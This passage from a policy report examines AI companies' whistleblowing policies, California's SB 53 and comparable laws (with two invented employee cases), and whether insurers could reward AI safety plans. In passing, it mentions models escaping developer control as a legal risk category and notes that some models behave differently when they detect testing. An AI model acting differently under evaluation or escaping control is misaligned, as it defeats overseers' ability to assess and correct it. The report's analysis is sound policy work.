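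Small differences in the scores mean little. Google's score rose by 0.7 although Google reported no change, so the scoring must have changed. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes it, and full marks there would have raised its score to 5.6. Google got 10 for each of the four items specific to AI safety, but the table shows their average as 9. Correcting the average would raise Google's score to 5.8, above Anthropic's. The three companies' policies seem roughly equal on paper, but outsiders can check only two of them, and Anthropic's only in part.

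Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the survey, which it had not done for the previous edition. It said it is developing a channel for staff to report breaches of its safety framework or catastrophic dangers, anonymously if they choose. However, at Meta's request, an arbitrator barred a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute concluded that such enforcement undermines the policy's reasonable score.

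xAI's reason for keeping its policy private was that it "only applies to xAI employees", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The same excuse would be available to almost any employer, and it ignores people who are deciding whether to join. xAI also reported that it had no specific deadlines. It did not answer the 2026 survey, so its latest score relies on old information.

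### Verdicts by company

| Company | Publishing the policy (Level 1) | Publishing outcomes (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No visible effect on the decision to publish, which came before the campaign; possible effect on the 2026 text | No visible effect |
| Anthropic | Possible effect; the published policy is partial | No visible effect, despite its promise of monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | No visible effect | No visible effect |
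| Meta | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| xAI | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| Mistral | No visible effect | No visible effect |

The campaign gets no "documented effect" because no company statement or internal record ties a change to it. Anthropic deserves only partial credit. In December AIWI treated Anthropic's publication of its policy as a move to Level 1, but the campaign's table still showed the company below that level in June 2026. Even OpenAI falls short of AIWI's full description of Level 1, which includes appeals and enforceable rights. A campaign that uses levels should decide in advance whether publishing an incomplete document counts. Otherwise, companies can claim success too easily.

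### Why a superintelligence plan is harder to get

All six companies already claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, so AIWI was asking them to publish an existing document. By contrast, Evan Hubinger says Anthropic has no superintelligence plan to publish.

A whistleblowing policy is also easy to write, because lawyers can draft it from established models such as ISO 37002 and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Superintelligence plans have no accepted standard, so companies and campaigners would first argue about what one should contain.

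Of the five companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies when the campaign began, only one has done so in more than sixteen months, and only in part. A campaign for superintelligence plans would probably succeed less often, because those are harder to get companies to publish.

Levels like AIWI's could still help, if the lowest one required something companies can supply now. At Level 0, a developer would state officially whether it has a superintelligence plan. At Level 1, it would publish either the plan, with security details removed, or a list of its unsolved problems and a date for its next update. At Level 2, it would publish outside reviewers' findings on whether it was following the plan. Campaigners could already ask Z.ai to publish the internal strategy it says it has.

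## Reporting safety failures under whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws give staff rights that an employer can't take away by changing its own policy. Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has given such rights to staff at AI developers. The law gives useful protection to an employee who reports that a company broke its published safety framework, but it may not protect one who reports that the company has no plan for superintelligence.

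AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53. An insider thinking of relying on the law needs to settle several questions in order, because an early mistake can lose them its protection later.

### What the insider saw

SB 53 protects reports that a company has violated the act. It also protects reports that a company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

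Violations are easier to show. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following it. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may mislead people about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Other violations include omitting required information from a transparency report and failing to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees can for the first time correct a company's public claims about its framework, though only in reports to the authorities.

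Reporting a danger is much harder. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
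- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some serious harms. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large. Hundreds of deaths might also fall outside it if they happened at different times and in different ways.

### Who may report

Any employee may report a violation of the law, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Only a "covered employee" may report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 defines the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

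It is unclear exactly which employees the law covers. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading includes only the team that deals with catastrophic risks. The company must inform covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year that they must acknowledge. An employee who has had to acknowledge the yearly notice has good evidence that the company considers them covered.

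The employer must also qualify as a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Others may have crossed the computing threshold without disclosing it, and Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for the law. An insider may know better than the public how much computing power went into a model.

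### The dispute over covered employees

Early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, traced the narrower definition to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The Public Press also found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways cover contractors, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

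In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch object most to the removal of protection for outside evaluators. If a company ignores an evaluator's warning, a non-disclosure agreement can stop the evaluator from taking it to the board or a regulator. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a hazard would do enough damage to qualify.

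The law's defenders thought wider protection would have too many drawbacks. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these rights, many more might use them unfairly against companies. He said his group took seriously developers' concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, stressed that it protects warnings about practices that may be legal. Relying on specialists may also make sense because their reports are likely to be better informed.

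The trade-secrets argument is weak, because SB 53 protects reports to managers and the authorities, not to the press, and exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. But some critics overstate the law's limits. The newspaper's comparison table lists warnings made before harm occurs as unprotected. But an employee can report a broken framework before anyone is hurt, and a catastrophic risk is by definition a harm that may still be prevented. The narrow definition of "covered employee" does the most damage when someone outside a safety role notices a danger that breaks no law, as an engineer training a model may well do before the safety team does.

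### Where to report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside safety group. Luskin (2025) adds in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that it's unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

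Large developers must also provide an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. But the law doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify who made a report, which could be easy if only a small safety team may use the channel.

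Employees don't have to use the internal channel first. They can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, where officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Attorney General may later pass a covered employee's report to other parts of government. The office must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but that list omits the employee's identity, so employees would be sensible to leave identifying details out of the report where possible.

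Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The Attorney General's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

### What protection follows

SB 53 helps employees most with the burden of proof. An employee who sues must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard matters because employers nearly always give another reason.

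A court can also grant a temporary order against retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. In deciding, it must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee who wins the case can recover legal fees.

Luskin complains that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or damages and lets employers insist on private arbitration. LawAI expects damages to be available in a retaliation suit, and it is probably right because the law adds to existing remedies rather than replacing them, but an employee may have to pay for a long legal dispute over the question. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes.

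### When to consult a lawyer

Employees should consult a lawyer before they copy documents, use the internal channel or talk to anyone outside the company. Ganz and Koch say AIWI and similar charities can arrange free legal and technical advice.

A lawyer can check whether California law governs the employment contract and whether the contract requires arbitration. Staff on government projects also need to ask about the developer's federal contracts, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with one.

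SB 53 lets a covered employee use the anonymous channel on a good-faith belief, but its protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". Someone with a sincere but thinly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the law's ban on retaliation if the company identified and punished them.

### Two invented cases

Ana tests models for dangerous cyberattack skills at a large developer in San Francisco. In its framework, the company promises to run a full set of tests before using any new model extensively in-house. She discovers that engineers used a new model heavily for six weeks before she tested it, yet the company claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework.

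Ana has a strong case because skipping the tests violated the framework and the transparency report may contain a false statement. She doesn't have to predict any deaths. She is almost certainly a covered employee, but she could report these violations even if she weren't. She can report to the Attorney General, through the internal channel, or both. Only the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty against the company, which could be up to $1 million per violation.

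Before reporting, Ana should check which document contains the promise. Anthropic, for example, has both a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a compliance framework. SB 53's definition of a framework may be broad enough to include both, but a company could argue that only the compliance document is binding. She should also check the exact wording, because she can show that the company missed a test due "before extensive internal use" but would struggle to show that it failed to run "appropriate tests at appropriate times".

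Ben builds data pipelines at the same company. In a planning meeting he learns that its leaders expect to build superintelligence within three years and have no plan for keeping it safe. He has good reason to be alarmed, but he may have nothing to report. SB 53 doesn't require a superintelligence plan, so the company isn't violating it by not having one. Ben isn't responsible for managing safety incidents, so he probably can't report a danger either. Even Ana might not be able to, because a missing plan for a system that doesn't exist yet is hard to present as a specific danger.

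Ben's position would improve if the company had publicly claimed to have a plan. That claim could be a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which any employee may report. The company might reply that the ban on false statements covers only statements about its frontier models, which SB 53 defines as models that someone has already trained. It's uncertain who would win, but campaigners still have a good reason to ask a developer's leaders to say officially whether they have a plan. If the answer is false, employees who know better may have something to report.

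### Illinois, New York and the European Union

| Law | Whom it protects | Dangers that break no law? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 with the Labor Code | Employees | Only for covered employees, above a high threshold | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 with the Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes, for any employee | SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Yes | In force |
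| EU whistleblower directive, for the AI Act | People with a work connection to the company | No; the report must concern a breach | Due to apply from 2 August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, contractors | Yes | Proposed |

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies California's definition of a covered employee, its anonymous reporting channel and its monthly updates. The bill omits California's clauses on burden of proof, court orders and legal fees, and sets no penalty for violating its whistleblower section.

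Even so, some staff may be better protected in Illinois. The state's Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who in good faith tells a government agency or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. SB 315 adds a clause to that act protecting anyone who in good faith discloses a violation of the new law. The act's first three clauses on retaliation specify who must receive the disclosure, but this one doesn't. A court might therefore extend it to an employee who goes to a journalist, though relying on that reading would be risky until a court accepts it.

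The Illinois duty to publish and follow a framework doesn't start until 2028, so for the first year an employee can't report a breach of it. The act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports under Section 30 from freedom-of-information requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the error, but it is another reason to get advice before signing a report.

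The law firm Davis Polk notes that the final version of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes such protections in an earlier version. Staff therefore have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than California's in several ways. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* lists former employees and individual contractors among those protected, and members of Congress among those who may receive a report. Employees usually have to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent or the supervisor already knows and won't act.

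A New York employee has two years to sue and can win reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages. But the employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for other reasons, and it doesn't have to meet California's "clear and convincing" standard. Ben would have a better chance in New York because he wouldn't need to be a covered employee, but he would still have to describe a specific danger.

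In the EU, people can report breaches of the AI Act directly to the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language and has a secure inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

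The European Commission's whistleblower channel for the AI Act opened in November 2025, but the EU's whistleblower directive was due to protect people reporting breaches of the Act from retaliation only from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive also covers relatives who could suffer retaliation at work and, under strict conditions, people who go public. It operates through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in California who sent a report to Brussels would probably struggle to use it against an American employer.

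### The gap in federal law

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Luskin, it would cover current and former employees and contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it would override arbitration agreements. In August 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch) still urged Congress to expand the proposals before it. Congress appears not to have passed the bill.

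For now, the main federal protection comes from securities law, which deals with deceiving investors rather than endangering the public. The Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation also excludes employees who report only internally, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers said Digital Realty had fired him for telling senior managers about suspected securities violations, but he had not told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The court ruled unanimously that he couldn't sue for retaliation under the act because it defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC.

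The ruling disadvantages employees who raise a problem internally first, as most employers ask. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports at public companies, but the employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can't get the double back pay available under Dodd-Frank. An insider who thinks a company has misled investors about safety should therefore ask a lawyer about reporting to the SEC before, or at the same time as, telling a manager. This has become more important at Anthropic since it went public. If a public company told investors it had a superintelligence plan when it didn't, an employee like Ben might have a securities violation to report.

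In July 2024, a whistleblower complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, rather than its models, became public. The whistleblowers said the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, made them give up whistleblower rewards, and banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding such reports, even if nobody has tried to make one. OpenAI replied that its policy protected staff who made lawful disclosures.

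OpenAI had promised in May, before the complaint, to drop its ban on criticism, so the complaint can't have caused that change. The complaint may have prompted the follow-up that the company sent to former staff in July, but the earlier scandal is about as likely a cause. No public enforcement action appears to have followed.

### Whether anyone has used these laws

No public case clearly shows an AI developer's employee using SB 53. The closest is a former xAI engineer's lawsuit, filed in a California state court in June 2026. The engineer, who now heads an AI safety think tank, says xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) also covered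 the suit. The suit would test SB 53 only if he relies on the sections the law added to the Labor Code, and discriminatory bias is not a catastrophic risk under those sections.

Two other disputes are less relevant to whistleblower law. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say it punished them for being outspoken, which the company denies. Their public dispute is not a claim under SB 53, which doesn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over loss-of-control incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a consumer and competition statute, and none of the plaintiffs is an employee.

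There are no official figures yet on how often the law is used. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish yearly anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Reports from other staff need not be included, so the figures may undercount use of the law. A low number would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that companies are behaving well, that they fix problems internally or that staff are afraid to report. No one has yet tried using whistleblower law to get a developer to publish a superintelligence plan.

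### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove any commitment it might break. California's SB 53 gives them wide latitude to do so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" creates almost no legal risk, unlike a firm promise to halt training at a certain capability level.

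Under the law, a false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but there is no such exception for failing to follow a framework. Companies therefore have more reason to be vague about what they will do than about what they have tested and found. This is bad for superintelligence plans, because their most important parts are commitments about when to stop and who decides.

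The evidence for this effect is weak. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and other developers also weakened theirs. But the reasons Anthropic gave, such as competition, would have existed without the law. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the stricter tier. Bad publicity and private lawsuits probably worry companies more, and both can also follow a broken voluntary promise.

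Legislators can also make vague frameworks legally risky. California requires a framework to describe how a developer "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics, and lets a state office write further rules. A framework too vague to meet New York's standard could break the law. Comparing the frameworks in force before and after 1 January 2027 should show whether the stricter wording makes any difference.

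Campaigners asking for a superintelligence plan can reduce the problem by asking companies to split the plan between two documents. A company could discuss unsolved problems candidly in a document separate from the legally required framework, with less risk of a fine for failing to carry out every intention. The few commitments that matter most, such as the capability level at which training stops and the name of the body that can restart it, belong in the framework itself. If the company broke one of those, an employee like Ana could report it.

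## How an insurer could reward a safety plan

An insurer that covers an AI developer may have to pay if the developer's systems cause harm, so it has a reason to ask how the developer keeps them safe. It also has some power to insist on an answer, because it can charge more, cover less or refuse to sell a policy. A safety plan could affect every part of underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions.

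### Underwriting step by step

1. Application. The developer says what it wants to insure and for how much, usually through a broker, who approaches insurers on its behalf. The most relevant policies are liability policies, which pay when the company harms someone else and that person sues. The insurer could begin by asking whether the developer has a safety plan.
2. Questionnaire. The insurer sends written questions about safeguards, past incidents and who is responsible for what. It could ask for the whole plan, or for the parts that bear on a very large claim, such as the capability level at which training would stop. It may not get full answers. In interviews for Woods and Moore's *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, underwriters of cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, said that brokers steered larger clients towards meetings instead of forms,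 and that some questions went unanswered.
3. Inspection. The insurer checks the answers, using its own staff or outside specialists. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect power plants, and their findings affect each plant's premium, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* For AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend performance tests and simulated attacks. An inspector could also compare the plan with what staff actually do, which the public can't.
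4. Price. The insurer sets the premium, and could charge less if the plan makes a claim less likely.
5. Limit. This is the most the insurer will pay. A developer that can't buy as much cover as it wants might value a higher limit more than a discount.
6. Exclusions. These clauses remove certain kinds of loss from the policy. Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related losses, and one could offer to restore some of that cover in return for a plan.
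7. Conditions. The insurer can require the developer to follow its plan, report changes to it or admit inspectors. If the developer breaks a condition or lied in its application, the insurer may refuse to pay. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models the resulting temptation: applicants can exaggerate their security to get a discount, but risk punishment if the insurer investigates after an attack.
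8. Renewal. Commercial liability policies usually last a year, so the insurer can regularly ask whether the developer kept to its plan. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would also have insurers reassess a developer after a significant change, such as a new frontier training run.

### Whether the plan would have to be public

An insurer needs to read a developer's safety plan to underwrite it, but the plan doesn't have to be public. Confidentiality helps both sides in some ways. The developer can include security details that it would remove from a public version, as Anthropic does with its roadmap. The insurer avoids giving evidence to people who sue the developer, since it would have to pay the damages.

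Something similar has happened in cyber insurance, where the lawyers whom insurers provide after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the record could come out in court (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Insurers left to themselves would probably get AI developers to write safety plans without publishing all of them.

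Publication does have some advantages for an insurer. Employees and outside researchers can notice when a company breaks a public promise, at no cost to the insurer. Publication is also more useful when many investors share the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Developers would have to disclose technical and operational risk measures publicly, because investors couldn't price the bonds otherwise.

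Weil wants the law to make insurers disclose their own risk assessments. Because an insurer loses money when its assessment is wrong, that assessment could be more informative than the developer's plan, at least about losses the insurer would have to cover. Without such a law, a campaigner who wants a public document would have to ask insurers to require one. An insurer might agree to require the developer to publish its criteria for stopping and show the insurer the rest of its plan in confidence.

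### What a safety plan is worth in premium

A simple formula gives a rough price for a policy:

premium = (expected loss + cost of capital) ÷ (1 − expense share)

Expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. Capital is the money an insurer keeps available in case claims exceed what it expected, and the investors who supply it want a return. The expense share is the part of the premium that pays for staff, inspections and brokers' commissions.

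The table compares two insurers selling the same invented policy, which has a $200 million limit and a 1% yearly chance of a loss that uses all of it. Expenses take 30% of the premium, and capital costs 8% a year. One insurer has to hold the full $200 million in capital for this policy, while the other needs only $20 million.

| | $200 million of capital | $20 million of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
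| Cost of capital | $16.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Premium | $25.7 million | $5.1 million |
| Premium if a safety plan halves the risk | $24.3 million | $3.7 million |
| Saving from the plan | $1.4 million, or 6% | $1.4 million, or 28% |

In the first case, most of the premium pays for capital. The plan makes the loss less likely but no smaller, so the example assumes that the insurer still holds the full $200 million. Even a plan that halves the risk therefore saves only 6%.

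The saving is $1.4 million in both cases, so a developer can judge whether a plan would pay for itself by comparing its cost with that amount, whatever the percentage. For a company with yearly revenue of $500 million, the saving is less than 0.3% of revenue. It might pay for a few people's time to write a plan, but it would hardly persuade anyone to delay a model.

The lower capital figure depends on spreading the risk. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, according to Trout's 2025 article. An insurer with only this policy would need the full $200 million, because a 1% chance of failure exceeds the 0.5% allowed. If it had 20 such clients, and an accident at one didn't make an accident at another more likely, more than two would suffer a full loss in the same year only about once in 1,000 years. The insurer could then hold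 $400 million for all 20, or $20 million each.

If all 20 clients rely on the same AI model, one flaw could cause 20 losses at once. The insurer would owe $4 billion, so it would again need $200 million for each policy. Such losses, which insurers call correlated, are a serious problem in AI because three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, as Trout and colleagues point out. Frontier developers may also share weaknesses in their methods, and a single court ruling could make several of them liable.

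Evidence that an accident would stay contained could therefore be worth far more than evidence that accidents are unlikely. Moving from the first column to the second saves $20.6 million, about 14 times as much as halving the risk. A developer hoping for a much lower premium might do best to explain how it would release a model to a few customers first and how quickly it could replace a faulty model. It would still need to convince the insurer that these measures would work if every customer wanted help on the same day.

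The invented premiums, about 13% and 2.6% of the limit, are within a plausible range. Trout gives typical premiums of 0.05–0.5% for cyber policies and 0.3–3% for policies covering technology companies' professional errors. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects cover for AI catastrophes to cost about 6–10% of the limit, and doubts that anyone would sell much more than $500 million of it.

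AI Frontiers estimates that its proposed bonds would cost 10–14% a year, but its formula would reward a safety plan more. Investors would receive the expected loss, which the article puts at 2% a year, plus four to six times that amount for taking the risk. If a plan halved the expected loss and the multiple stayed the same, the yearly cost would also halve, to 5–7%. Investors would probably demand a higher multiple, though, since they would still lose their whole investment in a disaster. How much a plan saves depends heavily on whether investors charge mainly for the chance of a loss or for the amount they could lose.

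### Harm above the limit

An insurer prices only the losses it would have to pay. Suppose the developer in the example also has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe, and a better safety plan would reduce that to 0.01%. The plan would prevent $45 million of expected harm a year. But the insurer would pay only $200 million of the losses from a catastrophe, so its expected loss would fall by only $180,000. With the insurer's expenses included, the developer's premium would fall by about $257,000, less than 1% of the expected harm prevented.

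The threat of lawsuits doesn't make up the difference. An essay in Noema argues that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse it gets. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay its damages judgment-proof. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that an AI system might help someone deploy a virus more destructive than COVID-19, which by one estimate it cites cost the United States $16 trillion.

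Weil accepts that insurers would have no more at stake in such catastrophes than a paid auditor. He argues that insurance would still help because many precautions against ordinary losses also reduce extreme ones. His examples include better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, since better containment would have prevented an ordinary, insurable loss.

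The overlap is smaller for a superintelligence plan, because no ordinary claim depends on when a company would stop training or who could let it resume. Policies also last only a year, so if a developer expects to build superintelligence in three years, its plan barely affects this year's claims, and an insurer that becomes worried later can decline to renew. An insurer has a much stronger reason to ask for a good safety framework for the models the developer already uses.

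### The case for insurers as private regulators

People often take less care when someone else will pay for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. Advocates of "regulation by insurance" believe insurers can more than offset this, so that insured companies cause less harm than they would without insurance.

Law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting and using the information needed to regulate safety. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators aren't paid for performance. Insurers earn more if they judge risks well, and they already do much of what a regulator does, such as setting standards and checking conduct.

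In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) gives several reasons why insurers would help their clients become safer. Safer clients are cheaper to cover, so an insurer can offer lower premiums and win more business. Once it has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money. Large companies also value advice on managing risk. Insurers can also profit from precautions that no client would pay for alone. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, which benefits an insurer that covers the whole street. Safety research at one AI company can help its rivals in the same way.

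Weil compares insurers with the auditors that developers would choose and pay under several current proposals. An auditor can win business by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, but a lenient insurer has to pay the claims when it misjudges a risk. He also expects insurers to charge extra when they can't tell how risky a system is, which he calls "a tax on opacity and misalignment". This is the most direct financial argument for a developer to give an insurer its safety plan, because making its risks easier to judge could lower its premium.

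Some precedents are encouraging. Fire insurers backed the laboratory, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories and still certifies electrical products. Workplace injury rates in the United States halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable and insurers sent in safety engineers. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. According to Trout, their estimate was roughly right, while the latest government report at the time put the rate at once in 20,000 reactor-years.

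It's hard to say how much insurers contributed to these successes, because factories also got better machines and governments regulate nuclear plants closely. The insurers' forecast shows that they could judge a risk even with few accidents to learn from, but it doesn't show that they reduced the risk.

Studies of behaviour are more informative. Trout's 2025 article cites one in which American drivers who accepted closer monitoring by their insurers became 30% safer. But these drivers had volunteered, and a car insurer can observe driving far more easily than an AI insurer can observe research. The article also finds that insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, seems to reduce harm, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increases it. Trout takes this as a hopeful sign for insuring against AI catastrophes. But money can largely repair the damage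 from even a large oil spill, which may not be true of the worst AI accidents.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI insurance grows. He did the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it.

### The case against

The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often reduce harm below what it would be without insurance. In their view, much of what insurers do only offsets the moral hazard that insurance creates. One example is the deductible, the first part of a loss, which the client pays itself. According to Trout, they regard it as simply a gap in the insurance. He replies that even a small deductible can make a client much more careful.

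Their argument about competition is harder to answer. If an insurer spends heavily on making a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower premium the following year and benefit without having spent anything. An insurer that paid experts to examine a developer's safety plan would face the same problem. Trout agrees that competition can weaken insurers' efforts, and he prefers a specialised insurer that developers would jointly own. Its staff could understand a superintelligence plan, but its owners might be reluctant to demand a plan that none of them wanted to write. The largest companies can also insure themselves through a subsidiary, and then no outsider needs to see a plan.

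Insurers also have little data on losses from AI. Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI incidents to stay secret, as most cyberattacks did for years, and think insurers lack the technical staff to judge a developer's safeguards. Data from incidents that do become public will soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so an insurer could be pricing this year's systems with evidence from much weaker ones.

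Trout thinks people make too much of the missing data, because testing an AI system to destruction is far cheaper than doing the same to a nuclear reactor. That is a good answer for existing models, although some behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. It doesn't help with a superintelligence plan, because the system hasn't been built and so can't be tested.

Without good evidence on safety, insurers tend to base premiums on a client's revenue and industry. A developer then pays the same premium whether or not it has a safety plan. Trout points out that even these crude premiums rise as a company does more, which may slow a race between developers.

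Liability insurers can also lower their losses without reducing harm, for example by helping clients win in court. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, add that insurance won't make companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable. Insurers therefore have no reason to ask about a danger that nobody could sue over.

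### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of these arguments. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many people in government and business hoped at the time that insurers would work out which protections were effective and reward clients for adopting them.

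Woods and Moore later checked whether insurers were doing this. They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and brought together several earlier studies.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| 9 interviews at Lloyd's | Underwriters gave discounts for good security overall, but couldn't say what any one protection was worth |
| 235 regulatory filings in the US | 45% of the pricing formulas ignored information security |
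| 44 application forms | Insurers collected only "very rudimentary information" on technical systems |
| 24 application forms, compared with two security standards | Many forms left out whole sections of the standards |
| 15 interviews in Sweden | Security could earn a discount in principle, but some insurers didn't give one in practice |
| 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals | 15% said that large attacks such as WannaCry had a moderate or significant effect on underwriting; 45% said they had none |

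Discounts were usually much smaller than the cost of better security. Insurers also gave discounts for protections that clients already had, which Woods and Moore compare to expecting cheap student cinema tickets to encourage people to go to university. Brokers further weakened the incentive to improve security by sending clients to the insurers that asked the fewest questions.

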